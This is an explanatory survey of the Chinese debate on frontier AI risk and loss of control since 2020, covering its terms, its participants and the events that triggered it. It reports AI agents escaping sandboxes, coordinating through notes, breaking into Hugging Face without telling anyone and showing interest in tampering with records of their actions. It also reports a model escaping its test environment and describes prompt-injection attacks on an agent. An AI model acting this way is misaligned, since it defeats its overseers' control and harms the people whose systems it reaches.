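# Chinese academic debate on frontier AI risk since 2020

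## What the debate is about and who takes part

Since about 2020, scientists, social scientists and lawyers in China have argued over whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause harm on a very large scale or escape human control, and over what governments, companies and researchers should do about it. They argue in journals, at conferences, in draft laws and in party newspapers, mostly in Chinese, and few people abroad follow them. At a congressional hearing in Washington in 2025, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments said he suspected that China had no parallel conversation about the risks. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, which profiles three senior Chinese researchers, calls that assumption "quite silly". It is hard to say how much of the Chinese debate concerns the dangers that worry researchers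 in San Francisco or London, partly because the main Chinese terms do not match the English ones.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with narrow systems in dangerous fields such as biological design. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) used the term this way in *The State of AI Safety in China*, following the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. In May 2024 they still counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are now far behind the most capable models.

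Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe, large-scale harm from frontier AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, separates misuse (滥用, *lanyong*) from accident (误用, *wuyong*) because he thinks they need different treatment. He wants legal constraints and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision from research through to use to deal with accidents. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Existential risk (生存性风险) is much narrower than frontier AI risk and covers only human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI-assisted cyberattack that blacked out a city, for example, would be a frontier risk but not an existential one.

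Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Writers often blur the two. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) used "AGI" for systems more intelligent than humans. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, though Chinese researchers, like many elsewhere, often use the term more broadly to include the values of a whole society. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, built an alignment test called FLAMES that checks a model for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

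### Anquan: one word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety (the system does no harm) from AI security (attackers cannot compromise the system). The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both, so readers cannot tell from the title whether a Chinese paper on "AI *anquan*" is about censorship, hacking or human extinction.

One side of *anquan* is censorship, usually called content security, which means keeping a model's output within China's legal and political limits on speech. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards for generative AI under the heading of *anquan*. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month, and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values",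 such as undermining national unity, head the list. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats talk of Taiwan's democratization as such a violation. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI returned stock statements about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes, including official ones.

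The hacking sense is closer to what an English reader expects. In March 2026, China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned users of OpenClaw, an AI agent, about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make the agent leak its user's data when it reads the page. *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of a specialist newsletter, covered the warning under the same heading as the rest of its contents.

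The clearest early statement about extinction risk came from Gao Wen, a computer scientist who gave a presentation on AI to Xi Jinping and other leaders in 2018. In late 2023 he wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department. He noted a risk that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity" and called for AI that is safe, controllable and aligned.

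A single document can cover all of these meanings. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the standards committee TC260 issued in 2025, is official guidance on all kinds of AI risk. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, said in a commentary reported by China Daily that it protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Translators have settled on "safety/security" as an awkward compromise. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used it when he translated a state think tank's report in *ChinAI #343*, and Zhou, Ng and Tse use it wherever the Chinese is ambiguous.

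Foreign analysts disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen also contributed to the censorship standards, and concludes that the pledge probably puts political security first. The overlap shows that the same companies work with both meanings, but not that the signatories meant only the political one. Two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper with Singer on international AI safety. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) gives better evidence about the leadership's priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published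 an essay on six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security, where he listed fabricated audio and video, automated accounts and "public-opinion warfare".

Ding is less worried about the overlap. He told Sixth Tone that work on security can provide a basis for work on the risks of more advanced systems. His example was the registry of algorithms that China introduced in March 2022, which he thinks regulators could later use for AGI. He seems right about tools, but the overlap makes it impossible to measure Chinese concern about frontier risk by counting documents with *anquan* in the title, without checking which harms each document lists.

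### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Two glossaries suggest that "loss of control" is not an easier term, even though 失控 is its literal equivalent. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. The introduction to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that the two teams found they needed parallel lists of terms. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

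The entry on loss of control came later, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Its author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law. He reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI, and that writers generally treat it as whatever falls short of control. In ordinary usage, he observes, a thing is out of control when it stops working by the rules or by human wishes, or when people lose the ability to manage it. He adds the scenario in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, in which an AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Drawing on both, he defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives",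 or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it.

The second alternative is close to what English-speaking researchers mean, but the first is far wider. Read literally, it includes a delivery robot that turns down the wrong street, even when its owner can switch it off at once. Li's entry also lists a case that English-language writers would call misuse: extremists who use an AI system to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. In this case the knowledge is out of control, while the AI system does exactly what its user asks. A Chinese official or scholar who warns of 失控 may have any of these in mind.

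Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system". On that analogy, a company that sets an AI agent a goal and lets it choose its own steps would have overall control of the agent but might lack effective control of any single step. The idea is undeveloped, but it would let lawyers treat control as a matter of degree.

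Talk of machine "consciousness" or "self-awareness" causes a related confusion. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI, which Huang Tiejun of Peking University wrote with six colleagues, lists "uncontrollability of consciousness" as a source of danger. Neither warning is necessarily about inner experience. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that Zhang probably means stable long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and an ability to plan, which together would make a system an independent strategic actor. The essay also describes the 2021 paper as inconsistent, because elsewhere the paper seems to use "consciousness" to mean an efficient way of learning, which it recommends.

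### Who takes part

The participants come from several professions, with different habits of argument.

- Computer scientists at universities do most of the technical work. Zhou and colleagues identified 11 leading research groups in 2024, most of them at universities and most in Beijing or Shanghai.
- State-backed laboratories have their own scientists. Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does much of China's testing for dangerous capabilities.
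- Scholars of international relations treat AI as a question of power between states. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, whose article Arcesati and Creemers, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, discuss, argue that ChatGPT will reshape the global balance of power and that the United States uses its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony.
- Lawyers write unofficial drafts of a national AI law, with provisions such as special oversight for large general-purpose models.
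- Philosophers ask whether a machine could have a will or values of its own. Some computer scientists ask this too: Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants to give AGI a "heart" that holds human values.
- Researchers at state think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) under the industry ministry, write with officials in mind. Creemers describes their usual method: study the technology, weigh gains against risks, then recommend how the authorities should guide its use.

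Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Zhang Bo is both a professor and chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. Regulators, academics and companies wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* together (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some of the same senior figures meet foreign scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and leading Chinese AI thinkers set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA's origins.

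The community is small but has grown. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. Lee judges that the community has far less institutional authority than China's security and industrial bureaucracies.

### How to read what they say

The Chinese Communist Party limits what experts can say in public. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* sets out a more careful way to read their statements than taking them all at face value or dismissing them all as propaganda, the two mistakes foreign readers tend to make. Experts who understand the system generally keep quiet about beliefs that contradict party guidelines, and prominent people sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, specialists have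 considerable room to speak about their own field, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

The weight of a statement therefore depends on its subject and date. Chinese scholars have been fairly free to discuss whether AI could escape human control. In November 2026 even *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival, although jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, cautions that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Slowing AI down is a more sensitive subject. Lee reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" in September 2026. Chinese scholars who privately favour one now have a reason not to say so, which makes their silence poor evidence of agreement with the ministry.

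Much of what experts have said about the dangers is unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because many of the speeches the essay draws on were given in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English or to the foreign press. Their main effect has been on opinion inside China. The essay's author still thinks it plausible that some experts speak about AI safety to place themselves in a global class of far-sighted technologists, especially those who came to the subject recently and have said little of substance. Zhang Bo's position at RealAI gives him a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

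It is useful to compare researchers' warnings with the work their institutions do. Zhou Bowen complains that safety research lags behind research on capabilities, and his laboratory supports one of the largest clusters of safety work in China. Huang Tiejun has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, yet BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research. We also can't infer where policy is heading from a sincere and prominent warning. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate, much of which seems to have had limited influence on policymaking.

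### Concordia AI as source and participant

Much of what English readers know about this debate comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that employs Zhou, Ng and Tse and publishes the *AI Safety in China* newsletter. Its first survey of the field appeared in October 2023. According to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, the survey was about 160 pages long and its stated aim was to close a gap in foreign knowledge. New editions followed, most recently in July 2026.

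Concordia AI also works in the field it describes. It and Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly published a framework for managing frontier risks, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models and the forum it held at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (2026). In the 2024 survey, it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but said that none of the fees related to the survey and that it takes no money from governments or political groups.

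Given its position, Concordia AI has an interest in showing that Chinese concern is real and growing, though its surveys include findings that weaken that case. The 2024 edition reported that industry associations cared mainly about content and data security, that three developers' published safety measures showed little attention to frontier risks, and that Ant Group's claim to have nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff working on ethics was hard to verify. The surveys' choice of subject probably matters more than any slant in the reporting. Zhou and colleagues leave out military AI and most of AI security, so a reader who relies on them sees the part of the *anquan* debate that most resembles the Western one. Sixth Tone's article of January 2024 took much of its evidence from a Concordia AI report and quoted Ng, one of the organisation's managers, so its agreement with Concordia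 AI is not independent confirmation.

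## The events that set off the debate

Chinese arguments about frontier AI risk tend to intensify after something happens abroad, such as a model release, a public warning or an accident. Chinese technology media translate or summarise the foreign material within days. Academics then discuss it in talks and papers, and officials later adopt some of it, reject it, or do both at once. The sequence sometimes differs. In early 2026, for example, government agencies led the reaction to a new AI agent.

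### How foreign warnings reach Chinese readers

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. A day later AI Era (新智元), an influential WeChat account, posted a faithful and rather breathless summary for its mainland readers, comparing the power of AGI to a sword of Damocles. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes such treatment as typical, based on 61 mainland sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

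| Essay | Main argument | Chinese articles found | Likely readership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The United States should keep its lead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
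| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of a US-China race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

The WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced (机器之心) published the best summaries. Each has millions of followers, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. Large financial and technology outlets covered all four essays, but state-affiliated bodies gave them little attention. The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

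Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, based on the finding that 85% of the sources took no position on what they reported. This is evidence that Chinese readers have encountered these ideas, but little evidence of whether they accept them. Still, anyone in China who followed the technology press in early 2026 could have read fairly accurate versions of the main Western arguments about loss of control.

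Most of what Chinese editors left out concerned China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays, and only 18% of those covering Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of that essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Duff thinks the most likely cause is self-censorship by individual writers and editors, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some articles did discuss the passages on China.

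How this reading affects policy is harder to document. Duff relies on work by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI regulation, who describes academics, journalists and company researchers digesting foreign debates and bringing them into rule-making. That is plausible, but nobody has traced any of these 61 articles to a particular rule. Chinese academics also bring ideas home themselves. In April 2026 Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the AI researcher Zeng Yi appeared on a panel about existential risk hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders, and several Chinese sites then ran a commentary on Sanders's proposal for an international treaty.

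### From GPT-3 to the Bletchley summit, 2020 to 2023

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The announcement set off a race in China to build a larger model. BAAI released the first of its Wudao models that December. In the summer of 2021 it presented Wudao 2.0, a family of models with a headline figure of 1.75 trillion parameters.

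The scientists who built these models wrote little about severe harm. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China’s Large Language Model Landscape*, studied 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022 and found some discussion of ethics or governance in the papers or announcements for 12 of them, more than many foreign observers had assumed. These discussions usually covered biased output, misuse for fake news and the energy used in training, and loss of control was not a main theme. As an example of biased output, the developers of Yuan 1.0 showed that a leading question could make their model say that female fertility is the basis of women's social status.

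GPT-3 worried BAAI because OpenAI did not offer access to the model in China. A BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". He compared building large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own.

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 put AGI risk on the conference agenda. Sixth Tone reported that the 2023 BAAI conference was the first to set aside a full day for speeches on the subject. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used his speech there to call for cooperation with China. Local governments in Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu and Guangdong introduced measures to promote AGI and large models, and some of these measures also called for alignment research. Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who founded an AI company in 2023, also changed his focus. He had previously talked about deepfakes and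 bias, but by November 2023 he was proposing that at least a fifth of AI researchers should work on safety.

The open letters of 2023 shifted the discussion from whether to worry about AI risk to what measures to ask for. The first, from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in the development of models larger than GPT-4. Huang Tiejun of BAAI was among the signatories. In November several Chinese academics joined an international call to spend a third of AI research funding on safety. Sixth Tone, drawing on a report by Concordia AI, found that the state had made no major investment in safety research by the end of that year. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong who studies how to interpret models' inner workings, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not get funding.

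In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The declaration gave Chinese scientists an official text to cite when they raised frontier risks, and Gao Wen's newspaper articles about human extinction appeared at around this time. The government's interest predated the summit, which probably sped up a change that was already under way. In October 2023 the foreign ministry had published an initiative that supported an international institution to govern AI under the United Nations (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, also announced a project on "deep alignment" that month. The regulator published its first official loss-of-control scenario in a safety framework of September 2024.

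### DeepSeek-R1, OpenClaw and Mythos

The next trigger came from China in January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems. Until then, Chinese scientists who warned about frontier AI were mostly warning about models built in other countries. Duff suggests that this "DeepSeek moment" may partly explain why the later Western essays received more coverage in China than the earlier ones.

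R1's effect on safety institutions is less clear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers January to March 2025, when one of China's seven top officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, and leading institutions launched CnAISDA at the AI summit in Paris. Singer and colleagues call the association's emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. But the Davos speech came in the same week as R1's release, and seventeen companies had signed their safety pledge the month before, so although R1 raised the stakes of these efforts, it did not start them.

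OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of "relatively high security risks" in some versions, and in mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned about prompt injection. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the claw in the agent's name. The phrase passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times.

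OpenClaw made the safety of agents a practical matter for ordinary users and for the security agencies, which arguments about AGI had rarely addressed. Researchers could work on it without taking a view on superintelligence. Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework covering an agent's whole life cycle, the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an auditing tool, and a team from CAICT and two universities found and patched a vulnerability.

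In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had escaped the closed test environment where researchers were examining it, reached the internet and emailed one of them. The company decided not to release the model publicly. Mythos was also exceptionally good at hacking. The Next Web, a technology news site, cites an assessment in which the model's first attempt at attack code worked more than 83% of the time. In June, the US government cut off all foreign access.

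Matt Sheehan said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that before Mythos, Chinese leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but had not decided what they thought of it. Chinese experts reacted to the model in different ways. An article that Concordia AI summarised in May 2026 cited Mythos as evidence that capabilities were advancing fast, and warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead a response. Many other experts were still focused on chip restrictions, content compliance and copyright, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Some asked why the United States kept presenting itself as the leader on safety when it had no basic federal law on AI.

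China's security establishment saw Mythos mainly as a foreign weapon that no Chinese institution could inspect. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in his September essay that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. This concern doesn't assume that AI systems have goals of their own.

### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 made the question of control more concrete. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and data. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes the other as more capable.

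OpenAI and two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller reports on 26 August, with Chinese translations. According to a summary in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, OpenAI's researchers had set about 1,200 agents to work on a test of hacking skill built from real software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. To solve them, agents escaped their sandboxes, left notes for one another, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. No agent alerted a human. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with records of their actions.

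The first Chinese reaction was patriotic. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the request, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", and state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control. Xinhua's account exaggerates the model's role. A Hugging Face manager credited GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the attack, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the two technical reports and found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to investigate the attack afterwards.

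Specialists took more interest in how the agents had behaved. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), co-founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, was struck by their persistence. He wrote that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so AI has changed the cost of an attack as well as the skill behind it. He wanted hard limits on an agent's running time, computing power, permissions and network access, with an automatic cut-off if it behaves abnormally. He also told his followers that the main lesson was not that Chinese models had beaten American ones. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, advised companies to treat every agent as a potential insider threat.

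*Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, reported on the incident on 29 August in neutral, technical language. It stressed that no human had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that safety researchers could no longer avoid the question of how to stop agents from amplifying risk by working together. The newspaper evidently took the risk seriously, even though in June it had attacked Anthropic, the American company that talked about it most. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) responded to a policy paper in which the company urged Washington to slow China's AI development.

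### September 2026: warnings and "fearmongering"

The two attitudes clashed in September. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under the state broadcaster CCTV, had published a long attack on Anthropic. It accused the company of serving Washington's arms race and described an "American disease", the sincere belief that American safety standards are the world's standards. The channel asked for a scientific definition of a threat that both countries could accept, rather than dismissing safety as a subject. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), it also said that before any substantive talks the United States must show that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Duff had found in May that the Chinese state had no coherent story of its own about transformative AI, but by the end of August an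 authoritative channel was supplying one.

In early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people who build the technology earnestly believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that proposed slowing, or "pacing", the development of frontier models. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. The essay also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and called for measures to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. It quoted Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, who called the argument contradictory because Amodei admitted that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation.

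Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later, on 14 September, with what Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, calls a sharp rebuke. The word "fearmongering" was reported around the world. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) describes the ministry's target as Amodei's call to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Because Amodei had combined a warning about AI with a plan to hold China back, a Chinese official could reject the essay without taking any position on whether AI might escape control. In another *Global Times* article that day, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts said that winning the race would not protect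 anyone from the shared risks.

Engineers were angrier than the diplomats. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that went viral. He expected AI to lead either to communism or to the world of *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which a few companies control nearly everything. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu was not optimistic about the technology itself. He expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and said he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. He feared that a few firms would own the most powerful AI, and wanted to prevent this by making it cheap and open.

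Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) argues that Chinese technologists had long assumed they shared their American counterparts' outlook, and were now discovering that some Americans saw themselves in a new Cold War. One Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference that summer, who read research papers and travelled widely, was baffled when Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning about democracy and export controls. The omissions that Duff documented may have contributed to the shock. Many people in China had read Amodei on the dangers of AI in January, but few of the articles had included his views on China.

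Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, objected more calmly on 17 September. He told reporters in Shanghai that American developers have so much computing power that they may perceive kinds of risk that Chinese developers cannot. In Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026), he adds that Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, while balancing development with risk management.

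Xu's factual claim is reasonable, since some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable models. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with the premise. But the recommendation doesn't follow from that claim. A company that cannot yet observe a danger in its own models can learn from others' reports of it, and the full account of the Hugging Face incident had been available in Chinese for three weeks. Xu also has a commercial interest in faster development, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment it would require.

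Chinese models had also begun to misbehave in similar ways. In August Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got round a sandbox belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites both cases as reasons China can no longer treat the alarm as an American obsession. She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has advanced, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

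The government, meanwhile, continued to plan for the danger. In a new version of its safety framework, also published in September, it warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Washington that AI must stay under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, as Lee points out. In November *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival. Gao Wen then told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not accept restrictions "because of one concern or another", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Three years earlier, Gao had written about the extinction of humanity. The two positions are compatible, since he still wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy, but by the end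 of 2026 he was putting the emphasis on development.

### Is the debate imported?

Most of the triggers came from American companies, but the dates suggest that the debate was not wholly imported. Huang Tiejun published an article on a machine "superbrain" in 2015, five years before GPT-3. A paper he co-wrote on the risks of AGI followed in 2021, when the developers of China's large models wrote mainly about bias, misuse and energy use, if they mentioned risks at all. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Zhang Bo told an audience at the Wuzhen internet conference that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

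Zhang's argument also differs from the one that Amodei and Coxon made famous. He traces the loss of control to the weakness of present methods, which produce systems that are fragile and hard to explain, so he sees it as an immediate problem. The 2021 paper is less independent of Western work. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that the paper's three sources of danger, which include models that nobody can interpret and unreliable algorithms and hardware, roughly match categories that Western researchers had already set out. The essay also treats Huang as unusual for having started so early, and the paper as one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of AGI. Before ChatGPT, only a few people in China were giving the subject serious thought.

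Foreign events therefore explain the timing and size of the debate better than its content. ChatGPT led a major conference to devote a day to what had been a specialist interest, and Mythos led the minister of state security to warn about a foreign model. But Chinese participants have often changed the question, from how to slow AI down to who will own it, or from whether a model has dangerous goals to how a company should limit an agent's permissions. Foreign triggers may also matter less from now on. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Liang Wenfeng have begun to discuss AGI and safety evaluation in public, according to Tsinghua CISS. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, so the next alarming result could easily come from a laboratory in Beijing.

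## The argument that AI could escape human control

The Hugging Face incident gave Chinese specialists a real case of agents doing things nobody had told them to do. Several of China's best-known scientists had already been arguing for years that people could lose control of AI. Their combined argument, made piecemeal in papers, interviews and speeches, has four steps.

1. AI systems will become more capable than people. Huang Tiejun has long expected AGI in about 2045, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, and predicts that it will do anything humans can do, orders of magnitude faster.
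2. People will not understand how these systems work. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that AGI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will always sort a list, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a chatbot.
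3. Some systems will acquire goals that differ from ours, or will deceive us. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warns in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that a superintelligence could amplify even a small mismatch with human values into a catastrophe.
4. People will be unable to stop them. Zhang Bo thinks this follows almost automatically once machines are more intelligent than we are.

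The argument depends mostly on the third step. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human player, and nobody can fully explain their moves, but nobody expects to lose control of them, because they pursue nothing outside the game. Anyone making the argument therefore has to explain why a more general system would develop goals that its makers did not choose. Chinese scientists give different explanations, and Zhang Bo has a second version of the argument that does not need this step.

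### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

One of the earliest detailed Chinese versions of this argument is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*; Liu, Zhang et al., 2021). Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen were among its seven authors. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project and published it in its journal. The paper traces the danger to three sources.

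The first is that people cannot interpret the models. The paper's example is a diagnostic system that runs on a "brain-like machine", a computer modelled on the brain's structure. The authors expected such machines to be a route to AGI. Doctors could estimate how often the diagnostic system was right, but could not find out which facts about a patient had led to the diagnosis, or whether noise in the signal had changed it.

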